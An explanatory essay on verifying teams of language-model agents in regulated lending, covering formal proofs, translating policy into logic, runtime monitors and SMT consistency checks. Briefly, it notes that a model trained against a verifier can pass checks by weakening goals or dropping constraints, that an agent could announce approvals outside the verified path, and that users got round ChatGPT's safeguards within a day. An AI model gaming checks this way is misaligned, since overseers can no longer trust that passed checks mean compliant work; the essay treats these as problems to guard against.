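# Formal verification, consistency checking and rule-conflict resolution for teams of language-model agents in regulated work

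## What is being checked, and what would count as a guarantee?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. Computer scientists developed it for hardware and software whose failures are expensive, such as compilers and distributed databases. Banks, insurers and hospitals now have reason to want it for less predictable systems: teams of software agents that run on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These institutions must follow rules on every loan, claim or prescription, and be able to show afterwards that they did.

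An agent here is a language model that chooses actions, such as calling a tool or messaging another agent, to complete a task. The language model only produces text. Ordinary software reads the text, carries out any request in it ("fetch the credit report for this applicant") and adds the result to what the language model reads next. This repeats until the task ends. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) list the parts that developers add around the language model, which are a profile that fixes the agent's role, a memory, a method of planning, a set of tools and a channel for messages. Much of this is text and connecting code. Two agents with different job titles may well be the same neural network with different instructions, in which case they can have the same blind spots.

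In a multi-agent system, several agents, often working with people and ordinary software, divide a task and exchange messages. In regulated work, the division of labour tends to copy a procedure that people already follow. *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) describes such a system, which reviews chatbot replies about self-harm for compliance. A first agent labels each reply safe, unsafe or uncertain. A triage agent sends the uncertain replies to a risk agent or a legal agent, and any that they cannot settle go to a person. The permitted hand-overs form a fixed graph without loops, so every case ends in a label or human review.

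### A mortgage lender

Financial firms already use agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) says that BNY, a US bank, reports 20,000 employees building agents on its internal platform, and that agents at DBS in Singapore draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The startup Vesta supplies agents for mortgage lending, and its product would count as high-risk AI in Europe, according to Stanciuc's *Vesta raises $30M for AI agents that work on mortgage decisions* (2026). According to Cadena 3's *Vesta asegura 30 millones de dólares para revolucionar el sector hipotecario* (2026), many of Vesta's customers first have a person approve the agent's work and then let it handle some loans alone, and a few use agents for the underwriting decision itself. The lender remains responsible either way. Univest, a US bank, is more cautious. Its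 head of mortgages says in WTOP News' *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026) that AI there summarises complicated tax returns and a human decides.

A hypothetical lender might fall somewhere between these two. An intake agent reads the application and payslips and records the figures in a file. A credit agent gets the applicant's credit history and calculates monthly debts as a share of monthly income. A compliance agent checks the file against the lender's rules, and a letter-writing agent drafts and sends the decision. A human underwriter can sign exceptions.

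One applicant has a monthly income of 5,000 and monthly debts of 2,300, which is 46% of income. The lender's ceiling is 43%, which allows debts of 2,150 on this income. The applicant is 150 over, so the lender may not approve the loan unless the underwriter signs an exception.

The ceiling is a norm, a rule saying what an agent must, may or must not do under stated conditions. Checking whether the lender kept to it in a given case requires the trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results in one run of the system. The trace shows whether the signature came before the approval letter or a week after it, which can't be determined from the letter because it is the same in both cases.

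### Why a good average is not enough

If tests show that the system handles 99% of applications correctly, then at 10,000 applications a year it gets 100 wrong, and nobody knows which. The lender cannot offset these against the other 9,900, because the ceiling applies to each case separately. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), a firm can certify only that a particular recommendation on a particular account satisfied the rule that governs it. Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency (a US bank regulator), and colleagues build the same idea into a proposed certificate for agents in finance. Under their working draft, an agent that fails a safety minimum cannot be certified, however high its average performance, and every deployment has a named owner who answers for it.

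Averages can also hide which kinds of error a system makes. Joshi and Rudow's team of agents labelled 88% of 112 test items correctly, against 70% for a single agent, and cut the cases needing human review from about 17 to fewer than one. But the team passed 1.0 unsafe replies as safe per run, against 0.2 for the single agent. That difference is within the margin of error, so it does not show that the team was worse at catching unsafe replies. Still, a hospital would care most about this error, and overall accuracy does not measure it separately.

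A language model can also give different outputs for the same input, often because developers let it pick its next word partly at random. Even without that randomness, small differences in floating-point arithmetic and in the provider's infrastructure can change the result, as *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) explains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the effect on 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, with the random choice of words switched off wherever the provider allowed it. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Four successes out of five give only 0.36. Scores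 stayed low across all the models, though accuracy rose considerably over the period.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once, and 12 every time. Neither study tested lending, and agents may well be more consistent on a narrow task with a fixed procedure. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that some small language models gave identical output on every repeat of financial tasks. Repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness, however, because an agent that has misread the ceiling as 48% will approve our applicant every time.

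More testing would help the lender find failures and would put some limit on how common the remaining ones can be, but that limit is looser than people tend to expect. If the true failure rate were 1%, about one in twenty test runs of 300 applications would still show no failures. Applying the limit to next year's applications also assumes that they resemble the ones tested. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, regard this assumption as the basic weakness of any purely empirical assessment. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

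### Model, specification, proof

Dalrymple and colleagues propose instead a guarantee with three parts: a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, a mathematical statement of what is acceptable, and a proof that the one satisfies the other. The description is the model. (The word is unfortunate here, since a language model is something else entirely.) The statement is the specification: a requirement written in a formal language, so that a program can check it. For the lender, let I be the monthly income and D the monthly debts recorded in the file. The specification could then read:

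> If any step of any trace sends an approval, then 100 × D ≤ 43 × I, or an earlier step records a signed exception for that file.

For our applicant the inequality asks whether 230,000 is at most 215,000. It is not, so only the exception can save the approval.

The model can describe only the ordinary software around the agents and assume that the agents may write anything. Approvals leave the lender through one function, which works only if the file has the status "cleared". Two pieces of code can set that status. One compares D with I and sets it if the inequality holds, and the other sets it when the underwriter signs an exception. Once a file is cleared, nobody can change its figures.

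The proof is now short. In any trace where the system sends an approval, either the comparison or the signature must have cleared the file, since there is no other way to clear one. If the comparison cleared it, the inequality held then and still holds at approval, because the figures have not changed. If the signature cleared it, an earlier step records an exception. The specification holds in both cases. Without the freeze on the figures, the proof would fail, because an agent could clear a file at 40% and then correct the debts upwards. The method is attractive because the proof covers traces that no tester thought of and assumes nothing about how the language models behave.

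All of that can be correct and the lender can still break its rule.

A proof covers only what the model includes. Suppose the letter-writing agent also has an e-mail tool for chasing missing documents. It can write "we are pleased to approve your loan" in an e-mail without the approval function ever running. Or suppose the intake agent misreads a payslip and records an income of 5,500. The ratio comes out at 41.8% and the comparison clears the file. The proof still holds, because it concerns the recorded income and the model contains no payslips. Experience with conventional software suggests that errors do collect in the parts a proof leaves out. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examined the known bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. None were in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which prints the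 assembly instructions and which the proof does not cover. CompCert has still had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

The specification can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If one programmer stores the ratio as 0.46 and another writes the ceiling as 43, every applicant passes, because 0.46 is less than 43. Even the careful version above has a flaw, since a system that never approves anybody satisfies it. *MutDafny* (2025) shows the same problem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. After one block is deleted from a small program, the program returns an empty list for every input but still verifies. *MutDafny* also cites an earlier study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems. One error can also hide another. In a case from *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), engineers had replaced one component with a simplified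 stand-in to make the proof manageable, and a fault in the stand-in hid an error in the specification.

The proof can be valid and still be about a system that no longer exists. If the lender gives an agent a new tool or wider access rights, or the supplier updates the language model, the theorem is still true of the old system but may not be true of the new one. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues would attach any claim of reliability to one exact deployment, including the language model's version, the tools, the access rights and, where there are several agents, who may delegate what to whom. Our short proof would still hold with a new language model, since it assumed nothing about the old one, but it would no longer hold if the system gained a second way of sending approvals.

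### Sound, complete, and in time

A checker is sound if everything it passes has the property, given its model and specification. It is complete if it passes everything that has the property. Suppose the lender installs a checker that rejects every approval above 43%. It is sound because it never passes a breach, but incomplete because it rejects our applicant even after the underwriter has signed an exception. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. A lender will usually want soundness first, though a checker that blocks too much legitimate business encourages staff to bypass it.

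Both definitions presuppose that a fixed procedure can settle the question. A program can check whether an exception is signed, but not whether the reasons given for it are adequate, which is a matter of judgment. Rhodes tested whether language models can at least tell these two kinds of condition apart. Four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on conditions drawn from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, their agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

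The results were more worrying for the rules of a working agent. The four models classified between 29% and 71% of the judgment questions as checkable by code, and a newer reasoning model classified 92% that way. This is the more dangerous error, because a question sent to code by mistake never reaches a person. Rhodes had only 24 such questions and also took the reference answers from a language model, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but all five models tended toward this error.

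The timing of a check also matters. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, of which 15 check before a run, 8 during it and 6 afterwards; the rest fit none of these categories. The lender's proof is a check before the run. It can prevent harm altogether, but it requires the workflow, or the agent's whole plan, to exist in advance, and agents often make up their plans as they go. During a run, the lender can use a runtime monitor, a program outside the agent that checks each proposed action and can block it. The monitor works with improvised plans but cannot check steps the agent has not yet generated. An audit of the finished trace uses the most complete record, but it happens after the letter has been sent.

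### Four tools

Complete proofs are rare in practice, and four narrower kinds of tool do much of the work around them.

A logical consistency checker tests whether a set of statements can all be true together. Given the income of 5,000, the debts of 2,300, the 43% ceiling and the credit agent's statement that the applicant is within the ceiling, it should report a contradiction. In a common design, a language model translates the text into logic and a conventional solver searches for contradictions. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) applies this approach to patients who have several diseases with conflicting treatment guidelines.

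A rule-conflict resolver looks for normative conflicts, situations where no available action complies with every norm that applies, and helps decide which norm should give way. The lender might have one rule requiring a decision letter within a week and another forbidding any letter before the underwriter has reviewed the file. Both rules are sensible, but the lender cannot follow both if the underwriter is ill all week. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) applies this definition to rules for AI assistants. It finds, for instance, that when a user's code is malformed, a duty to preserve it conflicts with a duty to return code that runs. The program in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) gives its users a scenario that triggers the conflict and two suggested repairs.

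A detector of epistemic inconsistency checks for mismatches between an agent's beliefs and those of another agent, the evidence it received, or a later correction. If the file shows debts of 2,300 but the credit agent is still using an old summary that put them at 2,100, the agent will calculate a ratio of 42%, and its conclusion will follow logically from an outdated figure.

A counterfactual explanation module tells the applicant what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Here, debts of 2,150 or less, an income of about 5,349, or a signed exception would have been enough. The module calculates these answers from the rule. It is harder to determine whether the agents would really have decided differently on those figures, because that depends on how they behave.

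### Where the rules live

All four tools need explicit statements to work on, and an earlier generation of agents supplied them. Bădică and colleagues trace these agents to expert systems, which boomed in the 1980s. An early example, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. Such a system kept its facts and if-then rules in a knowledge base, separate from the program that reasoned over them. Its developers could *tell* it a new fact, which it stored and used from then on, or *ask* it a question and trace the answer back rule by rule. Mortgage lending has used similar systems. According to WTOP News, the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have run automated systems for more than 30 years, and these began as simple tests of whether an application met set criteria. In a system like that, the ceiling is stored as 43, and if someone changes it to 45, every later decision uses the new value.

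A language-model agent has no such entry. The ceiling is a sentence in its instructions, which the model processes using weights trained on vast amounts of text that may well include other lenders' ceilings. Bădică and colleagues observe that there is no real equivalent of *tell*. A fact in the instructions lasts only as long as the session, and retraining the network is expensive and changes it in other ways too. *Ask* also works differently. If the lender asks the compliance agent which ceiling it applied, the reply is more generated text, which may be false.

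The older systems failed on anything their authors had not foreseen, and somebody had to write every rule by hand. Language models can read an untidy payslip or an applicant's covering letter, which is why lenders want them. But a verifier could use an old agent's rule base more or less as it stood, while for a language-model agent somebody first has to write formal rules from a policy manual in ordinary English.

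## Can rules written in ordinary language be turned into logic without changing their meaning?

Writing formal rules by hand takes someone who understands both lending and logic, and few people do. Developers therefore give much of the work to language models. The name for this is autoformalization: machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language. Even a short clause shows why it is hard. Suppose the lender's manual contains this one:

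> The lender may not approve an applicant whose monthly debts exceed 43% of monthly income, unless an underwriter signs an exception. The lender must tell the applicant its decision promptly.

### One clause, step by step

The translator, human or machine, starts by choosing variables. I and D can again stand for monthly income and debts, and *approve* and *signed* can each be true or false. Every variable needs a description in English, because an agent will fill in its value from payslips and credit reports. The clause doesn't specify whether income is before or after tax, so whoever writes the description has to decide.

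Next comes the rule itself. With an arrow for "if … then", the obvious version of the first sentence is:

> approve → (100 × D ≤ 43 × I or signed)

This treats "unless" as "if not", but in everyday English the word often implies more. Someone who says "I'll come unless it rains" usually also means that they'll stay at home if it does rain. On that stronger reading, the lender would have to approve the applicant once the underwriter had signed. Suppose the underwriter signs, a valuer then finds that the house is worth less than the loan, and the lender refuses. The refusal would breach the rule only on the stronger reading. The lender almost certainly means the weaker one, but we infer that from what we know about lending, not from the grammar of the sentence.

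"Promptly" is harder to translate. Temporal logic, a formal language for describing order in time, can express "whenever the lender decides, it eventually tells the applicant", but a letter sent ten years later would satisfy that rule. The translator could set a limit of seven days, which makes the rule checkable but adds a number that isn't in the manual. Or the translator could make *prompt* a true-or-false variable that a person sets, which keeps the meaning but leaves the judgment to that person. Rhodes's finding that language models tend to treat matters of judgment as checkable by code suggests that they will often use a time limit.

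Undefined terms are the most dangerous, because the finished formula gives no hint that anyone made a choice. Say that 300 of our applicant's 2,300 in monthly debts goes on a car loan with four payments left. One translator counts every debt. Another assumes that loans about to end don't matter, and subtracts the payments on them, S:

> All debts: approve → (100 × D ≤ 43 × I or signed)
>
> Lasting debts only: approve → (100 × (D − S) ≤ 43 × I or signed)

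As before, the all-debts rule forbids approving our applicant without an exception. The lasting-debts rule allows it because 200,000 is less than 215,000. Both formulas are well formed, and the clause does not specify which is right.

### Well formed, solvable and correct

A formula is syntactically correct if it obeys the grammar of its formal language, and semantically correct if it holds in exactly the cases where the original sentence holds. A program can check syntax in milliseconds, but this check misses many errors in meaning. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists several, including reversed implications, misplaced negations, wrong numbers, possibilities stated as facts, and added content. If a translator reverses the implication in the lender's rule, for example, the lender must approve everyone under the ceiling.

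The best-known measurement of the gap is *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). It tests how well language models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal, and a conventional planning program then works out the steps. *Planetarium* converts each translation and a reference version into graphs of objects and facts, and adds any facts that the stated goal implies. A translation counts as correct if its objects can be matched one-to-one with those in the reference so that the graphs are identical, even if the names differ.

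OpenAI's GPT-4o produced well-formed problems 96.1% of the time and solvable ones 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model with extra training on the task, a version of Google's Gemma 2, reached 34.2%. Many of the errors occurred because the models declared types for the objects, which these versions of the tasks do not use. The models probably did this because many published versions do use types. A model could make the same kind of mistake by using another lender's definition of debt.

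These figures are now out of date, although Dantas and colleagues still relied on them in 2026 when they called specification the bottleneck for safe agents. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right, and 98.3% when it also saw a worked example. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 got 96.7% right at the first attempt and all of them after at most two rounds of repair. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, got only 26.7% right in the same set-up even after repair, so the improvement came from the models and not from an easier test.

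I would not carry the 98% over to a policy manual, a careful reader might object, and they would have good grounds.

Unlike policy manuals, Planetarium's descriptions come from templates and stay close to the formal version. When Rosa and colleagues moved on to problems with quantities and durations, over 90% of the two newer models' translations passed every automated check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. The matching test is strict and may reject correct translations, so the true accuracy is unknown. These results are relevant to lending rules, which contain many quantities and deadlines.

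A right answer doesn't prove that the translation is correct either. A formula with a ceiling of 45% correctly refuses our applicant at 46%, but wrongly approves the next one at 44%. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) is about wrong formulas that happen to give the right verdict. The problem also turned up at the bank JP Morgan, where Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues had GPT-5 translate plans into formal models for a conventional program to check (*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, 2025). The verdicts had an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 96.3%, yet in several cases a plan passed although the formal model did not fully capture its intent. GPT-5 scored higher, 99.65%, when it judged the plans directly, but translating them produces a model that somebody can inspect.

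### Translating more than once

A lender has no reference formulas to compare against, but it can have the same rule translated several times and use a solver to look for a case where the translations give different results. For the two debt rules above, the solver would return a case like our applicant's.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a round-trip check on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translates each rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again without seeing the original. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. At first, the two formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model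 and the body of law. After a language model diagnosed which step had gone wrong and redid it, the best combination reached 94.7%.

Agreement between the two formulas is limited evidence of a faithful translation. If the first translation drops the underwriter's exception, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. A separate language model that compared the original rules with their English reconstructions flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed. That model is unreliable on legal text, so the figure is rough, though it flagged rules that had failed about twice as often as those that had passed. The rules that were hard to repair are worrying for lending, because they included thresholds that depend on another quantity and exceptions, which sometimes came back with their meaning inverted.

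Comparing formulas also misses differences in how the variables are described. If our second translator had defined D as "debts that will last", the two rules would have been identical symbol for symbol.

Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrans*, also translate each formula back into English, but they use a simpler comparison that measures how many words it shares with the original, giving rarer words more weight. A lost "not" barely changes this score. Across 2,100 specifications, the solver's verdict on the translated formula was right 94.46% of the time. Keeping only the 68% of items with high scores did not visibly improve accuracy, which stayed at about 94%. Liu and colleagues say they are not trying to solve semantic correctness.

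Independent translations help most when they don't share errors, but language models trained on similar text may well misread a clause in the same way. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a check that avoids this by using a computer grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence. The check certifies a language model's formula only if the formula is equivalent to one of those readings. This could catch a dropped exception, but it would not show the lender which of two grammatical readings of "unless" is intended in the manual.

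### What Amazon's 99% measures

The most prominent commercial system of this kind is Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and a later version (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives fuller results.

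The system first splits the policy document into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables and rules, and the system merges variables whose descriptions are similar. People can then correct the result. When an answer arrives, three language models separately translate it into premises and a conclusion. By default, the system continues only if all three translations agree. A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy.

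An and colleagues tested this on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. They tested each answer three times, and nobody corrected the translated policies. Of the 1,689 resulting decisions, 1,131 concerned valid answers and 558 concerned answers that the system should not have approved.

| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were right |
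|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three translations, all agreeing | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Three language models as judges, no logic | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |

Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals by almost half, so any given approval was only slightly more likely to be correct.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the number in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A reader would naturally take this as the share of correct answers that the service recognises, which was 14.9% in the test above. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

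Only soundness reached 99% in that test. An and colleagues define it as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, so ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions gives 99.4%. Soundness in the logical sense allows no wrong approvals. The score also depends heavily on the mix of right and wrong answers being checked. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a checker that approves everything scores 99%, and one that approves nothing always scores 100%.

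An and colleagues defend the measure by saying that their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They accept the low recognition rate because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, by the system's own judgment. This design is reasonable for a customer-service chatbot, but the measure doesn't show how many good answers our lender's staff will have to review, or how well the system has translated the lender's own manual. The wrong answers in the test were also artificial. The researchers made many of them by removing conditions, negating claims or merging contradictory conditions, and real chatbots may make subtler mistakes.

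### Smaller steps and stricter training

Splitting a document into passages, as Amazon's system does, keeps each translation short but can separate a rule from its exception. In an airline's refund policy that An and colleagues studied, an early sentence ruled out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later section made exceptions, for instance for passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The system turned both into unconditional rules, which contradicted each other. The same mistake could easily happen with a mortgage manual that covers self-employed applicants in a separate chapter.

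A translation can also go through an intermediate language that is easier to write than logic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each requirement in stilted English, such as "always, if decided, then eventually notified". A conventional program converts this into temporal logic by fixed rules, so any mistake in meaning must come from the rewriting. Quansah and Bonnah then train the model against a verifier, rewarding it when its formula parses and is neither contradictory nor trivially true, and penalising formulas that need repair. Leaving out this training reduced the share of correct translations by more than 30% in relative terms.

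Even so, 86% of the formulas passed the verifier's tests but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. Part of the reason may be that the underlying model is much smaller than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. But the reward is also computed without comparing the formula with the original sentence, so the "eventually notified" rule receives the full reward even if the manual gives a deadline of seven days. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) warns of the same problem in planning, where a model can pass the solver's checks by weakening the goal or leaving out a constraint.

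### Settling for strict enough

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) starts from the observation that a formula can be useful without exactly matching the intended rule. If the lender enforces a formula, it must allow only what the intended rule allows. A formula that is too strict causes delay but no breach. If another program merely relies on the formula, for example by assuming something about every approved loan, the intended rule must guarantee everything the formula states.

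In their method, a language model proposes several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them by strictness in a structure called an entailment graph. Three candidates for the lender's clause might be, from strictest to loosest, "no approvals above the ceiling at all", the all-debts rule and the lasting-debts rule. A language model first confirms that the strictest formula satisfies the clause, and the search for a formula to enforce starts there. At each step, the model checks only whether the extra cases that the next formula allows also comply with the clause.

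Moving to the all-debts rule adds approvals above the ceiling that have a signed exception. The clause allows those, so the search continues. Moving to the lasting-debts rule adds unsigned approvals like our applicant's, whose total exceeds the ceiling only because of a loan that is about to end. The clause doesn't clearly allow those, so the search stops and the lender enforces the all-debts rule.

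A second search starts from the loosest formula and moves to stricter ones for as long as the clause guarantees what each one adds. Here it stops at once, because the clause does not clearly forbid our applicant's approval either. Acar and Goldweber call the cases left between the two results the ambiguity residue. These cases also make good clarifying questions for the credit department, such as "Does a car loan with four payments left count towards the ceiling?" Amazon's system does something similar when its translations disagree, by showing the user two of them and a situation in which they give different results.

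The two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. If the language model wrongly rejects a step, the lender gets a stricter formula than it needed. Only a wrongly accepted step can let a breach through. Acar and Goldweber prove, with proofs that a computer has checked, that if the model never wrongly accepts a step, the chosen formula is safe to enforce however poor the candidates were. (With very poor candidates, it may be a formula that forbids everything.)

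Experts judged the method's choice safe for all 20 of the cloud-security rules they examined, whereas a majority vote among the candidates gave an unsafe formula for 25% of them. Without the graph, the same language model also chose an unsafe formula for 25% and rejected every candidate for another 30%. In practice, the model still sometimes accepts a candidate it should not. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices in a further 152 cases, and there may be more, because they inspected only the cases that another language model had flagged.

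### Why the last step has no proof

Better models and cleverer comparisons will reduce these errors further, but they cannot prove that a formula matches what the manual's writers meant, because a proof relates one formal statement to another. To prove that the all-debts rule matches the credit committee's intention, someone would first have to write that intention in logic. The proof would then show that the two formulas agree, but not that the new one matches the intention, and adding a third formula would raise the same problem.

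Every method above therefore relies on a judgment that nobody has proved. *FOL-Proof* depends on its grammar producing acceptable readings, and Acar and Goldweber's theorem depends on the language model's answers. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) acknowledges that any mechanical definition of equivalence between a sentence and a formula can only approximate the one people have in mind.

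Sometimes the translation has no original intention to match. The committee may never have thought about car loans with four payments left, and whoever wrote "promptly" may not have had a specific deadline in mind. A translator who picks one reading is then making lending policy, and the lender should want someone with the authority to set that policy to make the choice.

Although we can't prove that a formula matches the original rule, we can test the match thoroughly. A credit officer who cannot read logic can say whether the applicant in our example should pass, and each such answer rules out every formula that gives a different result. Amazon's system uses a solver to generate test cases from the translated policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), it can also generate test questions from the source document. The two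 methods complement each other because cases generated from the formulas alone are unlikely to reveal a rule that the translation left out.

Expert review improved results in one small test. After several hours of human correction to the airline's refund policy, Amazon's system approved 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and wrongly approved none of the 18 others, down from two. About a third of the test items had not been used in making the corrections. Finding no errors in 18 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of around 15%, so a lender would want a much larger test before relying on the result.

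The lender's board can also adopt the formula as the official version of its own credit policy and treat the English as commentary. The formula then has no earlier text to misrepresent, although its variables are still described in English. The lender cannot do this with a statute, because the legislature chose the wording and the courts decide what it means.

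## How does a logical consistency checker work, and what does its verdict mean?

Suppose the credit committee has adopted the all-debts rule as policy. The compliance agent receives our applicant's file with a message from the credit agent that reads "approved". Before anyone writes a letter, a consistency checker tests whether the message can be true, given the rule and the figures in the file.

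A set of statements is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes all of them true at once. "The underwriter signed" and "the debts are under 2,000" are satisfiable together, but "the debts are under 2,000" and "the debts are over 2,100" are not. If every variable is either true or false, a program called a SAT solver can search for an assignment. Lending rules also contain numbers, so the lender needs an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Most SMT solvers have two components. One treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and looks for a pattern of truth values that fits the logic. The other checks whether any numbers fit that pattern. If none do, the first component rules the pattern out and tries another, until it finds one that works or has none left.

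### Two questions for the solver

Call the rules R, the facts P and the claim C. For our applicant:

> R: approve → (100 × D ≤ 43 × I or signed)
>
> P: I = 5,000, D = 2,300, not signed
>
> C: approve

The checker uses the solver to run two tests. The first tests whether R, P and C can all be true together. If they can't, the rules and facts refute the claim. The second tests whether R, P and the negation of C can all be true together. If they can't, the rules and facts prove the claim, because they leave no way for it to be false. If both combinations are possible, the rules and facts neither prove nor refute the claim.

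In our case, the answer to the first question is no. If *approve* is true, the rule requires either a signature or debts within the ceiling. Nobody has signed, and the debts are over the ceiling, so the checker refutes "approved".

Now suppose the file doesn't record whether the underwriter signed. Both questions then have solutions, one with a signature and an approval, the other with neither. The verdict is "open", and staff can see from the two solutions what to look for. Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) treat missing facts the same way in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*. They checked 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's financial regulator and let the solver try both values for any fact that a case report didn't mention.

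For an applicant whose debts are 30% of income, "approved" also comes out as open, because the rule forbids some approvals but never requires one. A checker that accepts only proved claims would therefore block every approval, while one that accepts any claim it can't refute would pass the file with the missing signature. The lender should instead test the claim "approval is allowed", defined as true exactly when the debts are within the ceiling or the underwriter has signed. That claim is proved at 30%, refuted for our applicant, and open when the signature is unknown.

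### Finding the statements that clash

A real file might hold a hundred statements, so a verdict of "contradiction" alone would not help the underwriter much. Solvers can usually also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the statements that is contradictory on its own. The most useful core is a minimal one. *Δ1-LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a set is minimally unsatisfiable if it is contradictory but every smaller subset of it is satisfiable.

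One way to find such a set is to remove statements one at a time. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether a language model's successive answers fit together, uses this method when the solver can't supply a core. Say our file also records that the applicant is 41 and wants a 25-year loan. The checker removes the age, finds that the rest is still contradictory, and leaves the age out. It drops the length of the loan for the same reason. When it removes "not signed", the contradiction disappears, so it puts that statement back. Five statements remain to explain the contradiction to the underwriter: the rule, the income, the debts, the missing signature and the approval.

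A case can have more than one minimal core. If the lender also requires proof of identity and the file has none, a signed exception fixes the first problem but not the second. Hsia and colleagues therefore ran the solver repeatedly and pooled the cores, which gave an average of about five violated terms per case.

A core shows which statements can't all be true, but not which of them is false. The credit agent may have been wrong to approve, or the intake agent may have counted a debt twice. Even a clear contradiction may mean less than it first appears to. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) checks the reasons officials give for public-benefits decisions. A contradiction there means that the stated justification fails under the law, but the decision itself may still be right. For example, if our lender refuses the applicant "because your debts exceed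 half your income", the refusal is correct even though the reason is false.

### Why not just ask a language model?

A good language model would probably reject our applicant too, and give the same explanation. Solvers have a clearer advantage in consistency over time. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) shows this with rules that have exceptions to their exceptions. In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft-certification law. When the researchers repeated each of the seven missed questions ten times, the model never answered correctly. By April it missed only one of the 68, although its name and version had not changed.

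That was an improvement, but a lender that had tested the model in March would not have known about it, and the next silent change could make the model worse. A compiled rule gives the same answer to the same inputs until somebody edits it.

Simpson and colleagues report accuracy figures for a solver-based eligibility checker made by Aethis, their employer. The checker scored 100% on the company's own 225 test cases, but the correct answers came from the same formal rules that the checker runs, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. It also beat three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal tasks. That test was fairer, but the company chose which nine tasks to include, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap.

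### A contradiction proves everything

The two questions are only meaningful if R and P can be true together in the first place. Suppose the lender's manual has a second rule, which requires approval for anyone who has been a customer for ten years:

> ten-year customer → approve

Our applicant is a ten-year customer, so one rule now requires the approval and the other forbids it, and no assignment satisfies both R and P. Adding a claim or its opposite can't change that, so both checks fail and the checker has both proved and refuted the same claim. If its programmer saved time by running only the second check, it will report a proof that the lender may approve. It will also report a proof of any other claim it is given, such as that the interest rate is zero.

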